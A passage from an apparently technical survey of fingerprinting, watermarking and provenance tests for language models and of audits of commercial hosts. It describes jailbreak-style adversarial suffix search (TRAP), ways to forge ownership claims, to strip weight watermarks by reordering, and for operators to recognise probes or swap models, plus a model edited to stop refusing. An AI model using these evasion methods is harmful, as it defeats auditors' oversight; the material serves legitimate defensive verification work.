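A maker can't plant a pair in a model that has already leaked. Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024), in *TRAP*, avoid this problem by adapting a technique for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce content it normally refuses to write. The technique adds a string of apparently meaningless tokens to a request and adjusts them until the model complies. TRAP uses the same search to make a model give a particular "random" number:

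1. Pick a target at random, such as 314.
2. Write a request for a random string of three digits, and add a suffix of arbitrary tokens.
3. Change the suffix repeatedly to increase the probability that the reference copy replies with 314. This search uses gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the answer, so it requires the weights.
4. Store the finished prompt and the target number.
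5. Send the prompt to the endpoint. If it replies 314, the test counts as a match.

In early attempts, the search often wrote the answer into the suffix itself, as "314", as part of a Roman numeral or as "quatorze", French for fourteen. Gubri and colleagues therefore reject any suffix that contains digits or number words.

The suffix is necessary because different models can give the same number most often, as in Bruckner's survey, and a new system prompt can change which number a model gives. When asked for four random digits without a suffix, Llama 2 13B always answered 4529 under its standard system prompt, but gave other numbers, such as 4289 and 8273, under other prompts.

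With the suffix, a single query detected the target model more than 95% of the time and falsely matched other models less than 0.2% of the time. An auditor can improve on both rates by using three prompts and requiring at least two matches. If the prompts work independently at exactly 95% and 0.2%, the auditor will detect the model 99.3% of the time and get a false match about once in 83,000 trials. Prompts that differ only in their suffixes may not be fully independent, so the auditor should measure the combined false-match rate on unrelated models.

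TRAP tests whether the endpoint runs the reference model, perhaps with minor changes. *ProFLingo* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar search to test whether one model was derived from another. It puts a string of tokens before a simple question, such as where the sun rises, and adjusts the string until the original model gives a chosen wrong answer, such as "north". The string should also produce that answer in models fine-tuned from the original, but not in unrelated ones.

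A string that repeated "The sun rises in the north!" several times might lead any model to give the target answer, which would spoil this test. Jin and colleagues therefore build the string only from tokens that are parts of words, and exclude keywords related to the target answer. One of their strings for Llama 2 7B still contains "norte", Spanish for north, so the filter isn't perfect.

To use ProFLingo, the auditor sends a set of these questions to the suspect endpoint and to several unrelated models, and compares how often each gives the chosen wrong answers. There is no fixed number of required matches, but a much higher rate at the endpoint suggests that its model descends from the original. Jin and colleagues treat this as a preliminary sign, and the result depends on which unrelated models the auditor chooses.

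### False claims of ownership

A match doesn't show who made the model, because a dishonest claimant could ask a rival's model ten questions, write down its answers, and present the questions and answers as pairs they had planted.

Chain & Hash makes this harder because a hash function assigns the answers, so the claimant can't choose them freely. The chance that all ten match what the rival's model already says is at most 1 in 256¹⁰. But the test requires only two matches. A forger could collect ten questions to which the model's replies begin with phrases on the list, then reorder the list, which changes every hash. Each new order has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of producing at least two matches, so a computer would almost immediately find an order that works. The hash gives little protection on its own if the claimant can choose the questions and the list after seeing the model.

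The owner can close this gap by publishing a commitment in advance. The owner calculates a hash of each pair together with a long random string, and publishes the result with a reliable date. In a dispute, the owner reveals the pair and the string, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Without the random string, an outsider who guessed the question could test every possible answer against the hash, because the answers may come from a short list. Adi and colleagues suggest publishing commitments on a dated public record such as a blockchain. The date must be earlier than the claimant's first access to the disputed model, or a forger could commit to pairs found by trial and error.

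A false claimant can also download someone else's model, plant new pairs in it, and claim to have made the original. Russinovich and colleagues settle such disputes by looking at the earliest published version. Suppose company P publishes a model with planted pairs, company A fine-tunes it and adds its own pairs, and a third company fine-tunes A's version. Both P and A can show matches on the third model. But P's pairs also match on A's version, while A's pairs don't match on P's original.

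Found pairs allow a different kind of false claim. If the test only checks whether two models give the same answer, a claimant can select questions on which unrelated models happen to agree. A targeted test prevents this by fixing the answer before the search starts, as TRAP does with 314. Even then, a claimant who holds the weights of both models could search for one suffix that makes both answer 314. A court could rule this out by having a neutral expert choose the target and run the search on the claimant's model alone. Found pairs can then link the endpoint to a particular set of weights, but they still can't prove ownership of an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can find them.

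### Who can make pairs and how they run out

To use planted pairs, an outside auditor has to persuade the maker to plant them before release and hand them over. Searching for pairs doesn't require the maker's help if the weights are public, but for a closed model only the maker, or someone the maker has given the weights to, can run the search. If the maker also operates the endpoint, it knows the questions in advance and could recognise them when they arrive.

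Trigger pairs are also poor at verifying exact weights. Makers want them to keep working after fine-tuning and other changes, so a quantized or lightly altered copy may still give all the expected answers. They are better for finding unauthorised copies than for showing that a customer is getting the full-precision model.

Once an owner reveals a pair to prove a claim, other hosts can block the question or train the model to answer it differently. Nasery and colleagues therefore assume that each pair works only once. At 100 questions per check, their 24,576 pairs would last for 245 checks, while ten Chain & Hash pairs would last for one. Owners who found their pairs by searching can search again for new ones, so Jin and colleagues argue that revealing old pairs does little harm.

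Adi and colleagues suggest two ways to make planted pairs last longer. The owner can plant as many sets as the model can hold without losing accuracy, then reveal them one at a time. The owner can also use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle this allows unlimited checks, but in 2018 the researchers had no efficient version. Their proof also assumes that both sides have the model. At a closed endpoint, the owner has to send the question itself, so the operator sees it even if the public never does.

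## Watermarks written into the weights

A model's maker can write a signal into the weights that, unlike a planted trigger pair, doesn't depend on any particular question. An auditor can read some of these weight watermarks only from the model's files. Others leave a statistical pattern in the model's text, which an auditor can look for through an ordinary endpoint.

### Marks read from the weights

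Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, describe what they believe was the first watermark for a neural network. The owner chooses a string of bits as an identifier and a secret matrix $X$ of random numbers, with one row for each bit. If $w$ is a list of weights from one layer, the owner reads bit $j$ as

$$b_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_i X_{ji} w_i \geq 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

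Suppose the weights are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, and the row is 1, 2, −1. The sum is 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.6, so the bit is 0. In an unmarked network, about half the bits will differ from the owner's identifier. The owner corrects them by training the network with an extra term in its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$E(w) = E_0(w) + \lambda E_R(w)$$

Here $E_0$ measures the network's errors on its normal task, $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the watermark, and $E_R$ measures how far the bits are from the identifier:

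$$E_R(w) = -\sum_j \left[b_j \log y_j + (1 - b_j)\log(1 - y_j)\right], \qquad y_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i X_{ji} w_i}}$$

In the example, $y$ is 0.354, so this bit adds 1.04 to the loss if the owner wants a 1 and 0.44 if the owner wants a 0. If the owner wants a 1, training therefore pushes the weights until the sum turns positive.

The mark has little effect on accuracy because many settings of a large network's weights work about equally well, and training can find one that also encodes the identifier. In a small image classifier, the test error was 7.97% with a 256-bit mark and 8.04% without it. When Uchida and colleagues instead changed the weights of a finished network without regard to its task, embedding every bit correctly raised the error to 10.57%.

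All the bits share the same weights. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) explains that they don't interfere because the rows of a random matrix are nearly perpendicular. The list must still contain more weights than there are bits. A mark is also easier to overwrite when there are fewer weights per bit. When Uchida and colleagues added another 256-bit mark, it corrupted 30.9% of the original bits in a list of 576 weights, but only 0.4% in a list of 2,304.

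A match proves nothing if the claimant chose the matrix after seeing the weights. Flipping the sign of every entry in a row of the matrix reverses that row's bit, so anyone can build a matrix that produces any identifier from any model. As with trigger pairs, the owner needs to publish a dated commitment to the matrix and the identifier before releasing the model.

### Marks that leave the answers unchanged

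Training a separate copy of a large language model for every customer would be expensive. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, avoid training by changing the weights in ways that cancel out. A model that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same result as one that multiplies by 4 and then by 1.5. An owner can also reorder the units in one layer and reorder the next layer's weights to match. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, allow several such changes, including scaling and rotating certain matrices.

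The choice of change carries the identifier. For a model with 32 layers, the method using reorderings works as follows:

1. At two places in each layer, choose 256 possible reorderings and number them from 0 to 255.
2. Write the customer's identifier as 64 bytes, each a number from 0 to 255, and apply the reordering that each byte specifies.
3. To read a suspect copy, apply all 256 reorderings to the original weights at each place and see which result is closest to the suspect's weights.
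4. Compare the recovered bytes with the identifiers on record.

Marking a 7-billion-parameter model this way took 3.5 seconds without a graphics processor. The owner needs only a few correct bytes to identify a copy, because an unrelated model producing random bytes would match at least eight of a customer's 64 only about once in five billion tries. If Mistral had marked each early-access copy this way, it could have traced the leaked miqu file to a specific customer.

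Queries can't reveal this identifier because the answers depend only on what the model computes. If two marked copies perform the same calculation, they give the same distribution of answers to every prompt. A test based on queries then can't tell them apart better than guessing would, however many queries the auditor sends.

In practice, rounding makes the copies differ slightly. Fernandez and colleagues found that the most probable next token differed in about 0.2% of cases after one kind of change and 1.8% after all three combined. An auditor might detect that two copies are not numerically identical, but the method provides no way to recover the identifier from those differences, which would also be mixed with ordinary server noise.

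A thief who knows the method can erase the identifier by applying new reorderings, which also leave the model's answers unchanged. The owner could still recognise the model but couldn't tell which customer leaked it. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) tries to prevent this by basing the mark on the product of the query and key matrices, which stays the same when changes to the two matrices cancel out. A transformer uses this product to decide how strongly tokens influence one another.

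### Marks read from the text

A text watermark makes a model slightly favour secretly chosen tokens. In a common scheme, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary into a "green" set and a "red" set at each step. It then adds a constant, $\delta$, to the scores of the green tokens before the softmax.

With $\delta$ = 2 and two equally likely tokens, one green and one red, the green token's probability rises from 50% to 88%. If the model instead gives the red token a 99% probability, the green token's probability rises only from 1% to 7%. The mark is strongest where the model has several reasonable ways to continue, so an auditor should ask for open-ended writing rather than short factual answers.

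An operator can apply this rule in the serving software, but anyone who downloads the model can leave that software out. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, put the rule into the weights instead. They froze one copy of Llama 2 7B and applied the green-token rule to its probabilities, then trained a second copy to produce the same probabilities without the rule. For a training text $x$, the loss is

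$$L(\theta) = \sum_t KL\left(G(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})) \parallel p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the weights in training, $x_{<t}$ for the text before token $t$, and $G$ for the green-token rule. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart.

The trained copy produced marked text with ordinary sampling at every temperature tested, including 0. For 200-token texts, the median p-value was 7 in a billion when the green set depended on one preceding token. When the green set depended on two, the rule was harder to learn and the median p-value was 0.1. Training five times longer reduced it to 0.012.

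The stronger mark raised the text's average perplexity, as measured by a larger model, from 11.8 for the unmarked model to 17.6, although much of that increase also occurred when software applied the rule. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, found that training only on the most probable tokens preserved performance better. The watermark in their versions of Llama 3.1 8B was detectable in about 98% of English texts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

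### The green-token test

To check a text, the auditor uses the key to work out which of its tokens were green. If $g$ is the green share of $n$ tokens, and $\gamma$ is the share expected in unmarked text, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)/n}}$$

Suppose 120 of 200 tokens are green, and unmarked text would average half. Then $z$ is (0.6 − 0.5)/√(0.25/200), or 2.83. The one-sided p-value is about 0.002, so an auditor who checked 1,000 unmarked texts would expect about two results this extreme.

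More text can make up for a weak mark. The table shows $z$ when half the tokens would be green by chance:

| Green share | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.83 | 8.94 | 28.3 |
| 55% | 1.41 | 4.47 | 14.1 |
| 51% | 0.28 | 0.89 | 2.83 |

The formula treats the tokens as independent, so a repeated phrase could count as new evidence each time it appeared. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, therefore remove duplicates and adjust the denominator. Unlike a two-sample test, the green-token test requires no reference copy, only the text, the key and the model's tokenizer.

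### A mark in one language

Gloaguen and colleagues limited the watermark to a single subject or language so that it wouldn't affect everything the model writes. In their main experiments, they trained the model to follow the green-token rule on French text, and on other text they penalised any rise in a token's probability above its original value. To check an endpoint, the owner sends 1,000 French questions, joins the answers (up to 200 tokens each) and runs one test on the combined text.

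This method was tested on three models with between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. In five checks of each, the test always found the mark in the marked version and never in the original. Average benchmark scores barely changed, but scores on a French benchmark fell by one to three percentage points. The mark remained detectable even when a system prompt told the model to answer in English. Most replies were then in English, but the French questions still triggered a weak bias that added up over 1,000 answers.

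The questions are hard for an operator to pick out because they are ordinary French. When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini to spot test questions, it detected none of them, although it detected the random strings of Instructional Fingerprinting. An operator who learned that French was the marked language could refuse all French requests, but would lose the customers who make them. The owner can also reuse the mark with new questions.

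### Noise added to one layer

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) marks text by adding small random numbers to the weights of one layer, rather than by choosing tokens to favour. The maker draws these numbers, $\xi$, from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and uses them as the secret key. They slightly change which texts the model is likely to write, without any further training.

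To test a text $y$ written in reply to a prompt $x$, the maker calculates its gradient, the direction in which the original weights would have to move to make the text more likely. If the marked model wrote the text, that direction should tend to agree with the added noise. The test measures the agreement:

$$\psi = \frac{\xi \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\sigma \left\|\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right\|}$$

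Suppose the layer has two weights, the gradient is (3, 4), and the noise divided by $\sigma$ is (1.5, 2). The gradient has length 5, so $\psi$ is (4.5 + 8)/5 = 2.5, with a p-value of about 0.006. For any text written independently of the key, by a person or another model, $\psi$ follows a standard normal distribution, so the false-alarm rate is known exactly.

Block and colleagues tested three models and found little or no loss of quality on three benchmarks. Detection improved with longer texts and was hardest for Phi-3.5-Mini, whose answers are more predictable. In their own comparison, GaussMark was somewhat harder to detect than a green-token mark but affected quality much less. The checker needs the original unmarked weights, but not the suspect's files or, in practice, the exact prompt. For a closed model, then, only the maker or someone the maker trusts with the weights can run the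 test.

### Comparing unmarked weights

An investigator who has both models' files can often tell whether the models are related without a watermark, because separate training runs produce different weights. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) lists HuRef and REEF among methods that need more than text answers. HuRef compares the models' weights, and REEF compares the internal values that the two models compute from the same input.

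In April 2026, Cisco released an open-source tool for such comparisons, the Model Provenance Kit. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, it first compares the models' architectures and, if that is inconclusive, combines five measurements of the weights. One checks directly whether corresponding weights are similar, which they almost never are in independently trained models. Another compares the geometry of the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Reordering those numbers in the same way for every token leaves the distances between embeddings unchanged, so this measurement should still work when such reordering defeats a direct comparison.

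The kit leaves tokenizers out of its score because unrelated models often share one. StableLM and Pythia, for example, use the same tokenizer but have no weights in common. In the Llama3-V case, the tokenizer was stronger evidence because its special symbols were new.

In Cisco's own test on 111 pairs of models, the kit classified 96.4% correctly. The published error rates imply three missed relationships and one false match. According to Help Net Security, the kit treats models with identical architecture specifications as related before it reads any weights. This could produce false matches, since independent developers can use the same design. The kit can also search about 150 known base models for a possible ancestor, but only if the suspect model's weights can be downloaded.

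### What these methods offer through an endpoint

| Method | What the checker needs | Works with queries alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret matrix | Suspect's weights, matrix and identifier | No |
| Changes that cancel out | Suspect's and original weights, identifiers | No |
| Green-token bias | Text, key and tokenizer | Yes |
| GaussMark | Text, key and original unmarked weights | Yes, for someone who holds those weights |
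| Comparison of unmarked weights | Both models' weights | No |

The green-token mark is the most practical for an outside auditor, but a positive result shows only that the text follows the secret rule. A fine-tuned or quantized version of the marked model may follow it too. An operator who has the key can also use the serving software to apply the rule to any substitute model, and another model can learn the mark by training on the marked model's answers. Gu and colleagues therefore advise against using watermarks to attribute text to a specific model.

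These marks suit a maker looking for unauthorised copies, because the host of a stolen model normally doesn't have the key. They are much weaker evidence when the maker is also the operator under inspection, because it chose the key. An inspector could ask to add a mark with its own key, but the operator would have to agree to serve weights the inspector had changed. Even then, the operator could train a substitute on the marked model's answers without knowing the key.

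## What survives fine-tuning, merging, quantization and distillation

Operators often alter a model before serving it. They may fine-tune it on their own data, average its weights with those of another model (merging), quantize it, or distil it into a different model. Xu and colleagues call a fingerprint robust if it stays intact through changes like these and changes in how people query the model, such as new sampling settings.

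Whether a probe survives depends largely on how close the model was to giving a different answer. Suppose the scores of its two leading tokens differ by a gap $g$, and an alteration shifts that gap by a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $s$. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, the probability that the other token takes the lead is

$$P(\text{change}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{g}{s}\right)$$

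where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows this probability for two illustrative values of $s$:

| Gap before the alteration | Slight alteration ($s$ = 0.1) | Heavy alteration ($s$ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 42% |
| 2 | almost 0% | 2% |

An owner tracing altered copies should ask questions on which the model strongly favors one answer, while questions on which it is nearly undecided are better for an inspector trying to detect small alterations.

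### Testing for descent

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether one model derives from another by comparing the tokens they would write next:

1. Draw up to several thousand short prompts at random, leaving out those that nearly every model would continue in the same way.
2. Record the most probable next token from the suspect, from its supposed parent, and from several control models. The controls should do similar work but can't be the suspect's ancestors.
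3. Calculate the share of prompts on which the suspect agrees with the parent, and the same share for each control.
4. Conclude that the suspect descends from the parent only if the parent's share is significantly higher than every control's.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the parent on 40% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 34%. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{0.40 - 0.34}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.37 \times 0.63 / 1000}} = 2.78$$

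and the p-value is about 0.003. The closest control needs a p-value of at most 0.05, the next closest half of that, the one after a third, and so on, which stops the false-alarm rate from growing as the tester adds controls.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 89% of the derived models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and 82% of those with fewer than 1 billion. Between 90% and 95% of its positive verdicts were correct. For the models under 1 billion parameters, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of derived models found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of correct positive verdicts from 95% to 92%. A larger sample makes even slight similarities statistically significant, including some that come from similar training data. The choice of controls matters more than the number of prompts.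 With only four controls picked at random, fewer than 10% of the positive verdicts on these small models were correct.

The comparison also requires both models to receive the prompt in the same form. This is a problem for auditors because commercial chat services place each message inside a template that the auditor can't remove. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) repeated the test on other models. The test achieved an AUC of 0.988 when every model received plain text, but only 0.556 when each received the format its developer recommends.

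The paper's own method, Stemma, avoids the problem by asking multiple-choice questions and counting only the chosen option. The auditor needs the original model's token probabilities, but only text from the suspect model. From 3,000 exam questions, Stemma selects 40 on which the original model keeps choosing the same wrong option when the options are reordered. It prefers questions where the original model strongly favours that option and an unrelated model seldom chooses it. Wrong options are more useful for telling models apart because good models choose the same right ones. The suspect answers each question four times, with the options in a different order each time. Its score is the share of the 160 answers that match the original's choice.

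In one example, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its base model on 39 of the 40 questions. Qwen3-1.7B, a separately trained model from the same company, matched that base model on 10, as many as random guessing would give.

The full test covered 56 public models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They formed seven groups, each containing a base model, its chat version and six other descendants. Most groups included fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled versions. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Stemma found 86 of the 98 true relationships (87.8%). When the researchers changed the system prompt, added retrieved documents or varied the sampling settings, it found 93.5% at the same false-alarm rate. Both figures pool all the models, so they don't show whether fine-tuning, merging, quantization or distillation lowers detection most.

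### The order of training as evidence

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that two unrelated models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own descendant. They therefore look for a trace that similar data can't produce. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and a model memorizes late examples slightly better than early ones. A descendant should therefore give slightly higher probabilities to examples from late in its ancestor's training. An independently trained model has no connection with that random order, even if it was trained on exactly the same texts.

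The tester calculates the probability that the suspect gives to each of $n$ training examples, then measures the rank correlation $\rho$ between those probabilities and the examples' positions in the training run. The test statistic is

$$t = \rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

With 100,000 examples, a correlation of 0.02 gives $t$ = 6.3, which would happen by chance about once in 8 billion tries. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the tester can also reduce noise by subtracting an unrelated model's log-probabilities.

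Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. They also compared two Pythia models of the same size, trained on nearly the same data in different orders. The training order of one was almost uncorrelated with the other's probabilities.

*Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced those models, had reported that training order has little effect on memorisation. The two findings are compatible because the earlier experiment counted passages a model could continue word for word. A slight rise in probability, spread over many passages, is far too small to affect that count.

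This test requires the training data in its original order, which usually only the model's maker has. It also requires the probabilities the suspect model assigns to texts the tester supplies. If an endpoint returns only text, the tester has to estimate these probabilities from repeated answers. Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested models using their text alone. They repeated the last part of the original training with the data in new orders and checked which version best predicted the suspect's text. This took a few hundred tokens of text, while a method without retraining took several hundred thousand.

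A tester who has both models' weights can compare them without queries. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes tests of whether two models started from separate random weights. These tests still work after long fine-tuning, and one identified which parts of Llama 3.1 8B went into Llama 3.2 3B.

### Fine-tuning

Trigger pairs can be less durable than ordinary behaviour. Zhao and colleagues compared several kinds on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text, after quantizing it or fine-tuning all its weights. They scored each kind between 0 and 1, with higher scores for better survival:

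| Trigger pairs | 8-bit | 4-bit | Fine-tuned on four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by training (Instructional Fingerprinting) | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.09 to 0.24 |
| Found by search (ProFLingo) | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.00 to 0.48 |
| Found by search (SIF) | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 to 0.67 |

SIF makes small changes to an ordinary picture until the model, when asked about it, uses more of a secret set of tokens than usual. While doing so, it also disturbs the model's internal values in the direction that weakens the signal most, so that the finished picture still works after the weights have changed. Even so, its scores fell to 0.31 and 0.37 on two fine-tuned versions that other developers had published. These results come from SIF's developers, who also ran the competing methods, and they may not carry over to models that read only text.

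Kuditipudi and colleagues note that fine-tuning also often destroys weight watermarks that appear in a model's text. These marks depend on the model favouring certain tokens, and further training on ordinary text teaches it not to. Marks read directly from the weights can last longer. In 2017, Uchida and colleagues reported that their mark, which is read using a secret matrix, survived fine-tuning of a small image classifier.

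With enough further training, a model's ordinary behaviour can stop resembling its ancestor's. Nvidia built Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5 from a Llama 3.3 model, but in Bruckner's survey of one-word answers it was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama, at a distance of 0.303. That is about midway between the median distance for the same model and the median for different models. Cogito v2.1, which another developer built from DeepSeek V3, was still closest to three DeepSeek models, at distances between 0.268 and 0.308. A distance of about 0.3 therefore does not reliably identify a model's family.

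Bruckner attributes the Nvidia result to heavy later training. If that training included answers written by Qwen models, it would also explain why the model moved towards Qwen, but the distances can't show whether it included them. An auditor who relied on the distances would have missed the Llama ancestry that Nvidia documents.

### Quantization

Natural fingerprints generally survive 8-bit quantization, which is why the naming methods could not separate a model from its 8-bit copy. Trigger pairs are less robust, as the table for LLaVA shows, and 4-bit quantization does much more damage than 8-bit. The effect also depends on the model. Using a basic search for trigger pictures, Zhao and colleagues measured a score after 4-bit quantization of 0.31 for LLaVA and 0.64 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

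A secret-matrix mark should be hard to erase by rounding, because it adds up many weights and their rounding errors mostly cancel. If each of $N$ weights is rounded to the nearest multiple of $q$, and the matrix entries have a standard deviation of 1, the error in the sum for one bit has a standard deviation of about

$$q\sqrt{\frac{N}{12}}$$

With 2,304 weights and steps of 0.01, rounding typically shifts each sum by about 0.14. If the owner trained the model until every sum was at least 3 away from zero, rounding would almost never flip a watermark bit. However, reading the watermark requires access to the weights, so it doesn't help someone who can only send queries.

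### Merging

Merging two models mixes their weights, so it can weaken a mark that only one of them carries. For a secret-matrix mark, the effect is easy to calculate because the sum for each bit is linear in the weights. If the marked model contributes a share $a$ of the merged weights, and its sum for a bit is $S$ while the other model's is $U$, the merged sum is

$$aS + (1-a)U$$

Suppose the owner wants a positive sum, $S$ is 3, and $U$ varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. In an equal merge, the bit flips only if $U$ is below −3, about 0.1% of the time. If the marked model contributes a quarter, the bit flips whenever $U$ is below −1, about 16% of the time. About 41 of 256 bits would then be wrong, compared with about 128 for an unrelated model, so the owner could still recognise the mark.

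Trigger pairs and text watermarks have no comparable guarantee of survival, because a model's answers don't change in proportion to its weights. Scharff and colleagues designed their 2026 text watermark to survive merging.

A merged model also has more than one parent, which complicates tests for descent. The test from Nikolić and colleagues requires the suspect to resemble the proposed parent more than it resembles any control, so it can reject a true relationship if another parent is among the controls. The tester should therefore leave out any control that might have been part of the merge.

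### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's answers and never receives the teacher's weights. Secret-matrix marks and reordered weights therefore don't pass to the student. A trigger pair passes only if the training data includes the secret question or something close to it. A green-token watermark can pass because it is in the text the student learns from.

Sander and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that a student model trained on watermarked text can pick up the watermark's bias. With access to the student's weights, they detected the bias with a p-value below 0.00001, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. The watermark's rule also has to be easy for a model to learn, like the one-token rule that Gu and colleagues tested.

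A simple calculation shows why the share of marked text matters. Suppose 60% of the tokens in the teacher's text are green, compared with 50% in ordinary text, and the student reproduces this excess in proportion to the share of its training text that came from the teacher. The number of independent tokens needed for a p-value of one in 100,000 is then:

| Share of training text from the teacher | Green tokens in the student's answers | Tokens needed |
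|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | about 450 |
| 20% | 52% | about 11,400 |
| 5% | 50.5% | about 182,000 |

A positive result shows that the student learned from marked text, but not how its developer got that text. Some of it may have come from web pages where other people posted the teacher's answers.

Stemma's benchmark classifies distilled models by where their weights came from, not by their teacher model. For example, it counts a Mistral model trained on a DeepSeek model's answers as a descendant of Mistral. Stemma's high detection rate therefore shows that a student's starting model often remains recognisable, but not that anyone can identify the teacher.

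Public accusations of distillation have relied on other kinds of evidence. In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models, but gave no details. When Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude in February 2026, it relied mainly on account records and network data. An operator can use these records to show who collected its model's answers, but outsiders can't check them by querying the student model.

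### Probes designed to break

A mark that survives alterations can't show that a model is unaltered. Stemma's benchmark includes a version of Qwen3-1.7B with weights edited to stop it refusing requests. The benchmark counts this version as a descendant of the original, so a match is the correct result. The same match would dangerously mislead an inspector who has approved the original model's safety behaviour.

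He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, developed probes for the inspector's problem. They considered a customer who uploads an image classifier to a cloud service and wants to know whether anyone has tampered with it. The customer has the weights, $W$, and searches for inputs $x$ whose outputs, $f(W, x)$, change as much as possible when the weights change:

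$$\max_x \left\|\frac{\partial f(W, x)}{\partial W}\right\|^2$$

If a model multiplies its input by a weight, changing that weight from 2 to 2.01 moves the output by 0.01 for an input of 1 and by 0.1 for an input of 10, so the larger input is more sensitive to the change. In a real network, a search for sensitive inputs adjusts the pixels of a picture while keeping its appearance ordinary. The customer records the correct outputs for these pictures before uploading the model and later checks whether the service still returns them. In tests reported by He and colleagues, this method detected more than 99% of the altered models.

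This is harder with language models because a program can adjust a pixel slightly but has to replace a whole token, and because rounding noise affects the answers to the most sensitive questions. The border inputs that Chauvin and colleagues use are a later version of the same idea, adapted to these conditions. Their test compares how often each answer appears instead of checking for one exact output.

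An inspector can learn more by using both kinds of probe:

| Robust probe | Sensitive probe | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | The claimed model, with no alteration large enough to detect |
| Matches | Differs | An altered version of the model, or a change in how the operator serves it |
| Differs | Differs | A different model, or one changed by heavy further training |
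| Differs | Matches | An error in one of the tests, or an operator that recognises some of the probes |

If the inspector recorded the reference answers on the operator's own servers, with an agreed number format and system prompt, a mismatch on the sensitive probe alone has fewer harmless explanations. But if the operator later changes the hardware, the inspector has to record the answers again and rely on other evidence that the weights stayed the same during the move.

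## What audits of real services have found

### Commercial hosts of open models

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran Model Equality Testing on 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models. They used Wikipedia passages for every model, and added coding and chat questions for the two smaller ones. They repeated each test ten times at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and failed an endpoint if at least half the repetitions raised an alarm. Eleven endpoints failed:

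| Host | Endpoints tested | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Microsoft Azure, Deepinfra, Together | 4 each | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

At that rate, random sampling alone would produce less than one failure in 31, so the differences are almost certainly real, but their cause is less clear. Gao and colleagues print three continuations of one passage by Perplexity's Llama 3 8B, and all three name the same publisher and year, while the reference copy's continuations vary. A server running the correct weights would produce this effect if it applied a lower temperature than the customer requested. A changed setting could also account for the size of the difference, even though Perplexity's version was about as far from the reference copy as GPT-3.5 Turbo is.

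A pass is also weak evidence, because the test compared characters and can barely detect 8-bit weights. All four of Together's endpoints passed, even though Together disclosed that it quantized its models. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together. The researchers declare this and state that they did not share the results with any host before publication.

Two years later, Bruckner compared one-word answers from different hosts of the same model on OpenRouter. Ten of 34 pairs of hosts were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Because the other 95% of different-model pairs also lie beyond that threshold, Bruckner overstates the result by describing it as a larger difference than two distinct models typically show. The distance between GPT-4 on Azure and GPT-4 on OpenAI's own service was 0.392, below the median of 0.463 for different models. The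 largest distance, 0.716, was between Llama 3.2 3B on Cloudflare and on Parasail. Bruckner lists updated weights, permitted quantization and caching as possible innocent causes.

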